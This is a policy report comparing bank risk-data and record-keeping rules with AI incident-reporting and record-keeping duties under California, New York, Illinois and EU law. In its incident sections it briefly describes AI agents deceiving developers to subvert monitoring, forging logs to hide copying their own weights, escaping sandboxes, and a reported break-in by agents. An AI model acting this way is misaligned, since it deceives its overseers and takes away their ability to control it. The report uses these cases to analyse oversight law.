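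The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from around the world, responded with its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which bankers call BCBS 239. The committee asked banks to control their risk data as strictly as their accounting data. Four of the principles deal with how a bank collects and combines the data.

Accuracy means the totals match the bank's underlying records. Banks should combine data mostly automatically, because people make mistakes when they copy figures between spreadsheets, and they need a "dictionary" so that every office uses terms the same way. Completeness means the totals include all material risks across the group, even those that don't appear on the balance sheet. Timeliness means managers get the figures soon enough to act on them, and how soon that is depends on how fast the risk can change. Adaptability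 means the bank can answer an unexpected question, such as how much it had lent to hotels in three countries as of last Friday. Anthropic faced a question of this kind when it searched its past test runs for intrusions.

### Speed and precision in a crisis

The Basel Committee expects banks normally to meet all the principles at once. It accepts trade-offs in exceptional cases, such as an urgent request about an unfamiliar risk, but not if they would materially affect a decision about risk. Directors and senior managers must know about any trade-off and the resulting weaknesses in the figures. Senior managers should set separate accuracy requirements for ordinary and crisis reports, based on how critical the decisions that depend on them are.

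Suppose a large trading partner looks likely to fail on a Monday morning. By noon the bank estimates that the partner owes it $2 billion, give or take $300 million, with one small subsidiary's figures still missing. On Thursday it has a checked total of $2.24 billion. The noon estimate is good enough if the bank can easily absorb a loss of $5 billion. But if a loss above $2.2 billion would force the bank to raise new capital, its managers need to know that the estimate is too rough to show whether the loss will exceed that limit.

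An AI developer that discovers a safeguard has been off could do the same. That day, it could give its managers a rough count of the affected conversations and state what the count leaves out, then produce an exact count later.

### Compliance after the 2016 deadline

The world's most important banks had until January 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles on risk data aggregation. The Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) found that only two of 31 such banks fully complied with every principle in 2022, and that no principle was fully met by all 31. The average rating for timeliness had fallen since 2019.

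These results make the banks look somewhat worse than they were. Most received one of the top two ratings out of four, and the second-highest means only minor work remains. Part of the decline may also reflect tougher inspections, or weaknesses the pandemic exposed. Even so, the banks had had almost ten years to do the work. The Basel Committee blames underfunded programs, old and fragmented computer systems, and boards that paid too little attention. Banks also kept changing their businesses, so they had to keep updating the systems they were trying to fix.

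No newer count seems to exist, but the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that banks still struggle to trace data from its origin to its final use, and that some can't reliably produce accurate reports at short notice. The European Central Bank inspected 23 institutions on site in 2023, but significant deficiencies remained at many banks, according to Forvis Mazars' *Pressure builds for EU banks to rapidly improve their risk data capabilities*.

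Supervisors can test a bank by asking for figures on a particular risk within a short deadline. The same test would work well for AI developers. An authority could name an old evaluation and give the developer two days to produce the transcripts, settings and grading code. This would take a well-organised developer very little effort.

### Citigroup

In August 2020, Citigroup meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. That October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The Federal Reserve ordered Citigroup to fix similar problems.

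In July 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup another $136 million for making too little progress, including on data quality. That brought the total to about $536 million. The OCC also required the bank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the work. It lifted this requirement in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in place. By then Citigroup had spent more than five years on the repairs, with OCC examiners working inside the bank.

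The Financial Times reported that in April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake, and a third caught it 90 minutes after it posted. No money left the bank, which reported the error to its regulators as a near miss. According to the newspaper, Citigroup counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. The drop is too small to prove much, but without the count nobody could check whether the bank's repairs were working.

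AI developers may need less time than the banks did. They have fewer old systems and subsidiaries, and their software already records transcripts automatically. But their products change much faster than a bank's loans, and they lack settled definitions of basic terms such as "incident". Lawmakers who give developers a few months to build accurate record systems should probably expect many to miss the deadline, and should require the simplest records first.

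### Rules for models that are sometimes wrong

Banks also rely on models, which in banking are quantitative methods for turning data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance on managing errors in these models was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's model is arguably an evaluation, because it also produces a number that managers use to make decisions.

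Under the guidance, a bank should keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and any restrictions on its use, along with who is responsible for it and when it was last validated. A variation that needs its own validation gets its own entry. An AI developer that changes an evaluation's prompts or grading model could likewise give the new version its own entry.

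Validators should generally be people who didn't build the model and have no stake in the outcome. They need the skill to find problems and enough influence to get them fixed. The guidance warns that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that favour them. A product manager at an AI company, for example, has little reason to question a test that found her new model harmless.

The documentation has to let people unfamiliar with the model understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledge that developers who know a model well may not see the point of writing this down, so banks should give them incentives to do it. Banks should also log all changes to the model's code.

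The guidance assumes that every model has some error. A bank therefore sets limits on acceptable error and compares the model's predictions with what happens. Suppose a model predicts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, the bank should expect two or three such losses. If it has twelve, the model is almost certainly understating the risk, and the bank should find out why and correct or rebuild the model.

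AI developers can seldom compare their estimates with outcomes in this way. A trading desk gets new results every day, but a developer estimating whether its model could help someone make a pathogen hopes never to see such an attack. When banks lack the data to validate a model, the guidance tells them to document the gap, inform senior managers and the model's users, and compensate with other controls. Adding a safety margin may not be enough if the original estimate is badly wrong. For an AI developer, following this guidance would mean telling the board that a low score is weak evidence of safety and keeping extra safeguards in place.

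Such guidance doesn't prevent failures by itself. In January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued it, a JPMorgan investment office was over its risk limit. The office switched to a new model that roughly halved its measured risk, which put it back under the limit. The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank's reviewers had approved the model. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on the office's trades that year and later paid $920 million in penalties. An AI developer that changes its grading method just after a model has crossed a danger threshold should expect the change to look suspicious, and its records should show who asked for the change and when.

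### The 2026 revision

On April 17, 2026, American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The new text describes the inventory as "common industry practice" and drops the requirement that an outsider be able to understand the documentation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

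The revision also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the revision, announced that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use these technologies. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for them. It covers whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if updates or new prompts can change its behaviour.

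The framework creates no new duties for banks, but regulators are already asking them about these records. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that three American agencies have asked banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents. A bank that buys an agent may need the developer's help to answer, so the questions could lead developers to keep better records even if no law requires them to.

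### Storage that refuses changes

Stockbrokers have a stricter duty. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 specifies how long and in what form the broker must keep them. Unlike the FDA's Part 11, these rules cover what to record as well as how to protect it.

A broker must keep its ledgers and daily records of trades for at least six years, and copies of business communications for at least three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. The broker must keep some documents, such as board minutes, for as long as the firm exists.

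In 1997 the SEC let brokers keep these records electronically if they used write-once storage. This storage saves each record with an expiry date and blocks any command to change or delete it before then. If a clerk enters an order for 1,000 shares and later corrects it to 100, the correction is saved as a new record and the original stays. In 2016 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that someone could alter.

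Brokers complained that write-once storage was outdated. Many did their daily work in ordinary databases and kept a second copy of everything just to comply. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which took effect the next year. A broker may now use a system that allows changes, as long as it keeps a complete audit trail from which the broker can recreate the original record.

AI developers could use write-once storage for transcripts, which should never change after the run ends. An audit trail is more practical for incident logs, because staff have to update entries as they learn more. Neither method ensures that the original entry is accurate.

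Settings that block deletion also have to work. In 2019 JPMorgan staff permanently deleted about 47 million messages from early 2018, many of which the bank still had to keep. They had relied on an outside archiving company's mistaken assurance that the system would block the deletion of those records. The bank then couldn't produce messages for at least 12 investigations, and it paid the SEC $4 million in 2023. Trying to delete a dummy message could have revealed the problem.

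### Business messages on private phones

A broker that archives all its company email can still miss important business conversations held elsewhere. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that over nearly three years employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that the firm had kept none of those messages. Senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy against this were among those who broke it. JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives.

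The regulators soon found the same habit across Wall Street. On a single day in September 2022, a group of large banks and brokers agreed to pay them $1.8 billion. By early 2025 the SEC had imposed over $2 billion in penalties on more than 100 firms for unrecorded messages, and the CFTC had separately imposed more than $1 billion. Some firms also punished their own staff. Morgan Stanley reportedly docked some employees' pay, in a few cases by more than $1 million.

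Most of these cases involved no allegation that anyone had used the messages to cheat a client, and many employees may have used WhatsApp because their clients did. In 2024 two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, argued that even a firm with a good compliance program can't capture every message, and that the agency should reconsider its approach. This is a fair objection to very large fines for imperfect compliance. But the lack of proven harm is weak evidence that none occurred, because investigators would have looked for it in the missing messages. The SEC had already begun to reward candour, and in the same month as the commissioners' statement it imposed no fine on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had found and reported its own violations.

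Even the regulator has had difficulty keeping messages. In September 2025, the SEC's inspector general reported that an automatic policy had wiped almost a year of text messages from the official phone of Gary Gensler, who led the agency through most of this campaign.

Staff at AI developers could easily do what the bankers did. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco sanctioned Google for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours during an antitrust lawsuit. If a law required developers to keep every internal message about safety, engineers who feared seeing their words in court might move their frankest discussions to private phones. Relying mainly on records that software makes automatically, such as transcripts and logs of changes to grading code, would be safer because staff can't avoid these just by switching apps. These records don't show why managers released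 a model, however, so the developer would also need a signed and dated record of that decision.

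## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most capable AI models since September 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 that month, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but an amendment in March 2026 rewrote it and moved its start to January 1, 2027. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

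Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws "substantially harmonized", while Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions almost word for word but set shorter deadlines, and only Illinois requires audits.

### Who the laws cover

All three laws apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

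A startup with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about the model such as its release date and intended uses, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to write a framework or summarise its risk tests. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers, so the startup would not face them.

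New York's 2025 bill set its threshold by a company's spending on computing rather than its revenue. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that this would have covered well-funded developers with little or no revenue, and foreign ones, including Chinese companies that generally earn less. The threshold of 10^26 operations measures computing rather than ability, so a developer that learns to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing may fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

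### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws have the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California statute in a database of AI laws, covers these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
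- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

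Most of this definition applies only after serious harm. If a foreign spy agency stole a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft. California's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages property.

Only deception by a model can be reportable as a near miss, and the conditions are strict. An agent that openly switches off a monitoring program may not have deceived anyone. An agent that lies to a customer doesn't meet the conditions, because it has deceived the wrong person. When engineers mistakenly left a safeguard off for Anthropic's contractor traffic for almost a year, no deception by a model was involved. Even the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is debatable.

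The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 was much broader. In New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a "safety incident" included the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Such an event qualified if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The contractor traffic might well have qualified. Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), from a trade group with over 1,200 members, objected to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that the definition was ambiguous and would make developers account for theoretical incidents they might be unable to track accurately.

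This point has some merit, since "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" leaves much room for dispute. But the final definition uses a similar phrase in its rule on deception, so the amendment removed most near misses from the definition but kept some of the ambiguity.

### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute doesn't define discovery. New York's final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows 72 hours from either a determination that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, but only from when the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief.

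In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Suppose a monitoring program flags an internal agent at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, an engineer reads the transcripts and sees that the agent forged log entries to hide that it was copying its own weights to another computer. The company asks a panel to investigate, and at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 24, the panel formally decides that this was a critical safety incident. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply.

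| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | March 3 | March 6 |
| New York, counting from a reasonable belief | March 3 | March 6 |
| New York, counting from a determination | March 24 | March 27 |
| California, if the engineer's finding is the discovery | March 3 | March 18 |
| California, if the panel's decision is the discovery | March 24 | April 8 |

A report on the same event could therefore be due on March 6 in Illinois and as late as April 8 in California. City & State describes California's law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitively taken place, which supports the later date. If that reading is right, a slow investigation delays the report, and the report may never be due if a panel never reaches a decision.

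The word "or" gives New York's wording a similar weakness. A developer could argue that it may choose between the two starting points and count from its own determination. A court would probably reject this reading because it would make the reasonable-belief rule pointless. Illinois avoided the problem by leaving determinations out.

When a deadline runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, a developer gains no extra time from a slow review panel. Like Europe's rule on data breaches, however, this still favours firms that monitor least, because none of the three deadlines runs from when a developer *should* have known. The main protection comes from the safety framework, which must describe how a large developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will review serious alerts within two days, leaving one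 unread for two months breaks the framework, and the state can seek a penalty.

A 72-hour deadline is also easier to meet because the Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. All three states let a developer file an amended report later, so the first one can be rough. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so an early mistake need not become public.

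### What developers must expressly keep

The three laws regulate in some detail what developers publish and report, but their record-keeping duties are narrow. In California and New York, a developer that redacts a document it has to publish, for instance to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years. Illinois has the same rule and also requires developers to keep audit reports.

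This retention duty applies only when the developer redacts something, so a vague summary carries a lighter recordkeeping duty than a detailed one with redactions. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help make a pathogen. If it publishes "The model scored [redacted], below our threshold", it must keep the score for five years. If it publishes "The model scored below our threshold", the retention clause doesn't apply because nothing was redacted.

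Redactions can also cover the most useful details. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, points out that testing procedures can qualify as trade secrets. If a competitor could copy a test after learning its basic idea, the developer might have to redact almost everything about it. Anyone checking the test would then need the unredacted file, which makes the five-year rule more valuable.

But the penalty clauses don't list a failure to keep that file. In California, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. A developer that deletes the unredacted score breaks the law, but this clause gives the Attorney General no obvious way to seek a penalty unless the developer also promised in its framework to keep the score. The New York and Illinois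 laws have the same gap.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact people but does not cover tests.

### New York's repealed rule on test records

The bill that New York originally passed, which the governor signed in December 2025, required a large developer, before deploying a frontier model, to record the specific tests and results used in any assessment that the law or its own safety protocol required. The record had to give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to make it "as and when reasonably possible" and keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. A first violation could cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million.

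For the test of 45 science questions described earlier, the developer would probably have had to keep the questions, prompts, settings, number of attempts and marking scheme, as well as the score. Someone else could then have run the same test, though their score might have differed somewhat.

This clause still had gaps. It covered tests "used in" an assessment, so a developer that ran a test five times and relied only on the last run could have argued that it didn't need to record the other four. The court condemned this practice in the *Barr* case. "Test results" might also have meant scores rather than full transcripts. State officials could request the safety protocol, but the bill didn't give them a right to request the test records. An earlier print from the New York State Senate had covered "any assessment" of the model, including ones that neither the law nor the protocol required.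 The legislature narrowed this wording before it passed the bill in June 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul then offered to sign the bill only if legislators agreed to rewrite it. City & State reports that her opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53, including the 15-day deadline. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief rule. They also won a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle risks, rather than just how they approach them. They lost the computing-cost threshold and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The amendment, S. 8828, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on California's text, which contains no rule on test records.

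A legal duty to keep replicable test records may have been in force in New York for about a week before the amendment changed the act's dates, too short a time to enforce it. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the original act as in force from March 19, 2026, and MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on March 27 that Hochul had signed the amendment.

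### The reasons for dropping it

In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said she wanted frameworks with standardised criteria, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). They also report that she tempered the bill because technology companies pressed their views aggressively. The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the closer match with California because it gave companies clearer expectations across state lines. The sponsors still presented the signing as a victory, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) describes it as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

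None of these statements mentions the test-records clause. It may well have disappeared because California had nothing like it and nobody fought hard enough to add it back. The governor's complaint about specificity is a poor explanation, since the clause was more specific about records than anything in the text that replaced it.

R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter from a coalition of technology and free-market groups, comes closest to arguing directly against the clause. The coalition warned that developers would spend too much time on "fixed documentation criteria" that technical progress could make obsolete, diverting resources from research. But the clause only required developers to document whatever tests they used, so the records would have changed along with the tests. The criticism would be fair if the state had prescribed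 particular tests or forms.

Security is a better reason for caution. A file detailed enough to repeat a bioweapons test could help an attacker who stole it, and the law would have required developers to keep such files for many years. Developers would have needed to store them as carefully as their model weights. This is a real drawback, but it is a stronger argument for strict access rules than for keeping no files.

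Supporters of the bill didn't defend the clause directly either. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the RAISE Act, argued that the bill's requirements largely matched what companies had already promised voluntarily, and that flexible legal standards suit a changing technology better than detailed technical rules. The first point weakens the objection about cost, since a developer that already documents its tests would have had little to add. The law would still have had a purpose even if it changed little at first, because companies can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient.

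New York could still use rulemaking to recover part of what it lost. S. 8828 creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. If the office required developers to report how they had tested a model before such an incident, developers would need to keep records of their tests. But the power refers to reporting and publication, so a rule that only required developers to keep records might be challenged in court.

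### Records that the other duties imply

A large developer will need more records than the retention clauses mention, because it can't easily perform its other duties without them.

A developer's most important duty is to comply with its own framework. The framework must cover how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews test results before release and manages risks from using its models internally. If a developer promises to test every new model for biological risks before release, it needs at least a dated result to prove it did. If it also promises to keep transcripts for three years, deleting them early is a violation that carries a penalty. However, developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty may therefore discourage them from promising much about records.

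Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any other schedule. Developers have to gather results to write these summaries, but the state receives only the summaries. Illinois requires the release summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". Machine-readable summaries are easier to compare across companies, but verifying their claims still requires the underlying data.

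No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and "was reasonable under the circumstances".

Suppose a developer announces that it found no sign of its new model hiding its actions from monitors, and an outside researcher later finds several cases. The developer could show that its statement was reasonable at the time if it had searched a sensible sample of transcripts and recorded its method and results. The exception would be much harder to use if the developer had searched nothing or couldn't show what it searched. Honest developers therefore have a good reason to keep the evidence behind their public claims.

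Developers have less reason to keep records of bad news when those records can be used against them. If a developer made a statement based on a search of transcripts, and an engineer had warned in writing that the search missed most of them, her note would help prove that the statement was unreasonable. The developer can also avoid this problem by claiming less. None of the three state laws protects candid internal assessments the way aviation rules protect a pilot's report.

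The state laws protect some employees who speak up. California and Illinois require large developers to let staff who work on critical safety risks raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and to give those employees monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone the employee has accused. This gives safety concerns a regular route to the board, which Boeing's engineers lacked. New York's final text does not require such a process.

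### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

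The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them at its offices and forbid copying or note-taking, which protects secrets but makes a detailed check much slower. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

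Illinois requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, but doesn't expressly require it to keep the transcripts that the auditor read. New York's repealed clause set the same period for keeping the test records themselves.

The audit may still lead developers to keep more records. An auditor who has to assess internal controls will ask for evidence that they work, as accountants do under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a developer without any can expect a bad report. The audit also covers the five-year rule on redacted material, which partly makes up for the missing penalty. But it covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, summaries and public statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would look at incidents mainly to see whether the developer had followed its framework.

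Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* notes that the audits remained "contentious among some industry groups". When New York considered a similar requirement, the Consumer Technology Association objected that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed auditing standards. Illinois has allowed about eighteen months for auditors to become available, but standards are still a problem because the Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but AI evaluators mostly lack. The first reports may therefore focus more on whether a developer followed its own procedures than on whether those procedures were adequate.

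Illinois's audit requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, so the R Street letter's objection that audits burden startups is weak there. A large developer might find it cheaper to skip the audit, because the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the legislature passed it, so summaries that mention mandatory audits describe an earlier version of the bill. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticises the final law for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to the developer, which only has to describe how it uses third parties. A developer could apparently comply by truthfully stating that it uses none.

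### Implementation and the federal bills

California's law, SB 53, has been in force the longest, and much now depends on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify several early choices that will shape the results, including how detailed frameworks must be and how the state sorts incoming incident information. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and they follow the "trust but verify" approach of the earlier California report, which leaves companies to design their own safety practices. They also argue that California needs stronger institutions for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

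One of the writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers now works at OpenAI. Their case for verification is convincing, but SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review the incident reports and summaries it receives without giving it express power to inspect the tests behind them. If the office doubts a summary, it may have to rely on the developer's cooperation or on an investigation by the Attorney General.

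Congress could replace much of this state law. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft that includes a testing requirement (Digital Policy Alert, *Senator released draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including testing requirement*, 2026). A House bill from July 2026 also includes one (Digital Policy Alert, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026). Neither has become law. President Trump has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. Berman and Oberfield report that he issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, warning states that they could be sued for doing so.

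A federal law could affect the states' rules without overriding them. California and New York may let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of theirs if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports. In both states, the developer would still have to follow its own framework and keep redacted material for five years. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the whole Act, but only if that standard also requires comparable independent audits.

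If Congress replaced the state laws entirely with a federal testing requirement that included a recordkeeping clause like the one New York repealed, developers would have a far clearer duty to keep records than any of the three states imposes now. Without such a clause, developers might have to run the tests but could throw away the results, and even the five-year rule on redacted material could disappear.

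## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. It applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, so it covers most of the same developers as the American state laws. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to postpone some of its requirements.

The Act has two sets of rules that require record-keeping. One covers high-risk AI systems, which are products used in sensitive areas such as hiring, border control and medical devices. The other covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and places extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. If a software company uses OpenAI's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the software company has to log what the tool does, and OpenAI has to test the model and track serious incidents involving it.

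### Logs and incident reports for high-risk systems

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the Act's purposes for these logs, which include identifying situations where the system may pose a risk and helping the provider monitor it after sale. The Act doesn't specify which data the logs must contain, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. It is therefore unclear whether the maker of the hiring tool must save every application and score.

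The AI Act sets a much longer minimum retention period for documentation than for logs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 18 requires a provider to keep its technical and quality management documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires it to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, but at least six months. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the provider may still have a full description of how the system should work but no record of how it treated her.

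Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and reviewing data from real use. The European Commission proposed dropping a standard format for the monitoring plan to give businesses more flexibility.

*Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The limit is shortened to 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

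The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Draft guidance warns against overwriting datasets or disabling monitoring tools, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A rule like this would be valuable for AI agents because engineers naturally react to an escape by patching the sandbox immediately, which can destroy the evidence of how the agent got out.

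Most of these requirements do not apply yet. Articles 12, 18 and 19 were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The amendments delayed this to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter that the EU did not postpone, so they formally took effect on August 2, 2026. But the EU did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also shows that the Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems therefore probably does not yet apply to anyone.

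### Duties for the most capable models

The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the Act has no revenue test.

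Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming, and must track, document and report serious incidents.

Providers must also keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results, and of any red-teaming. A provider could meet this requirement with a thorough written account and no transcripts.

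The code of practice supplies much of the detail. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

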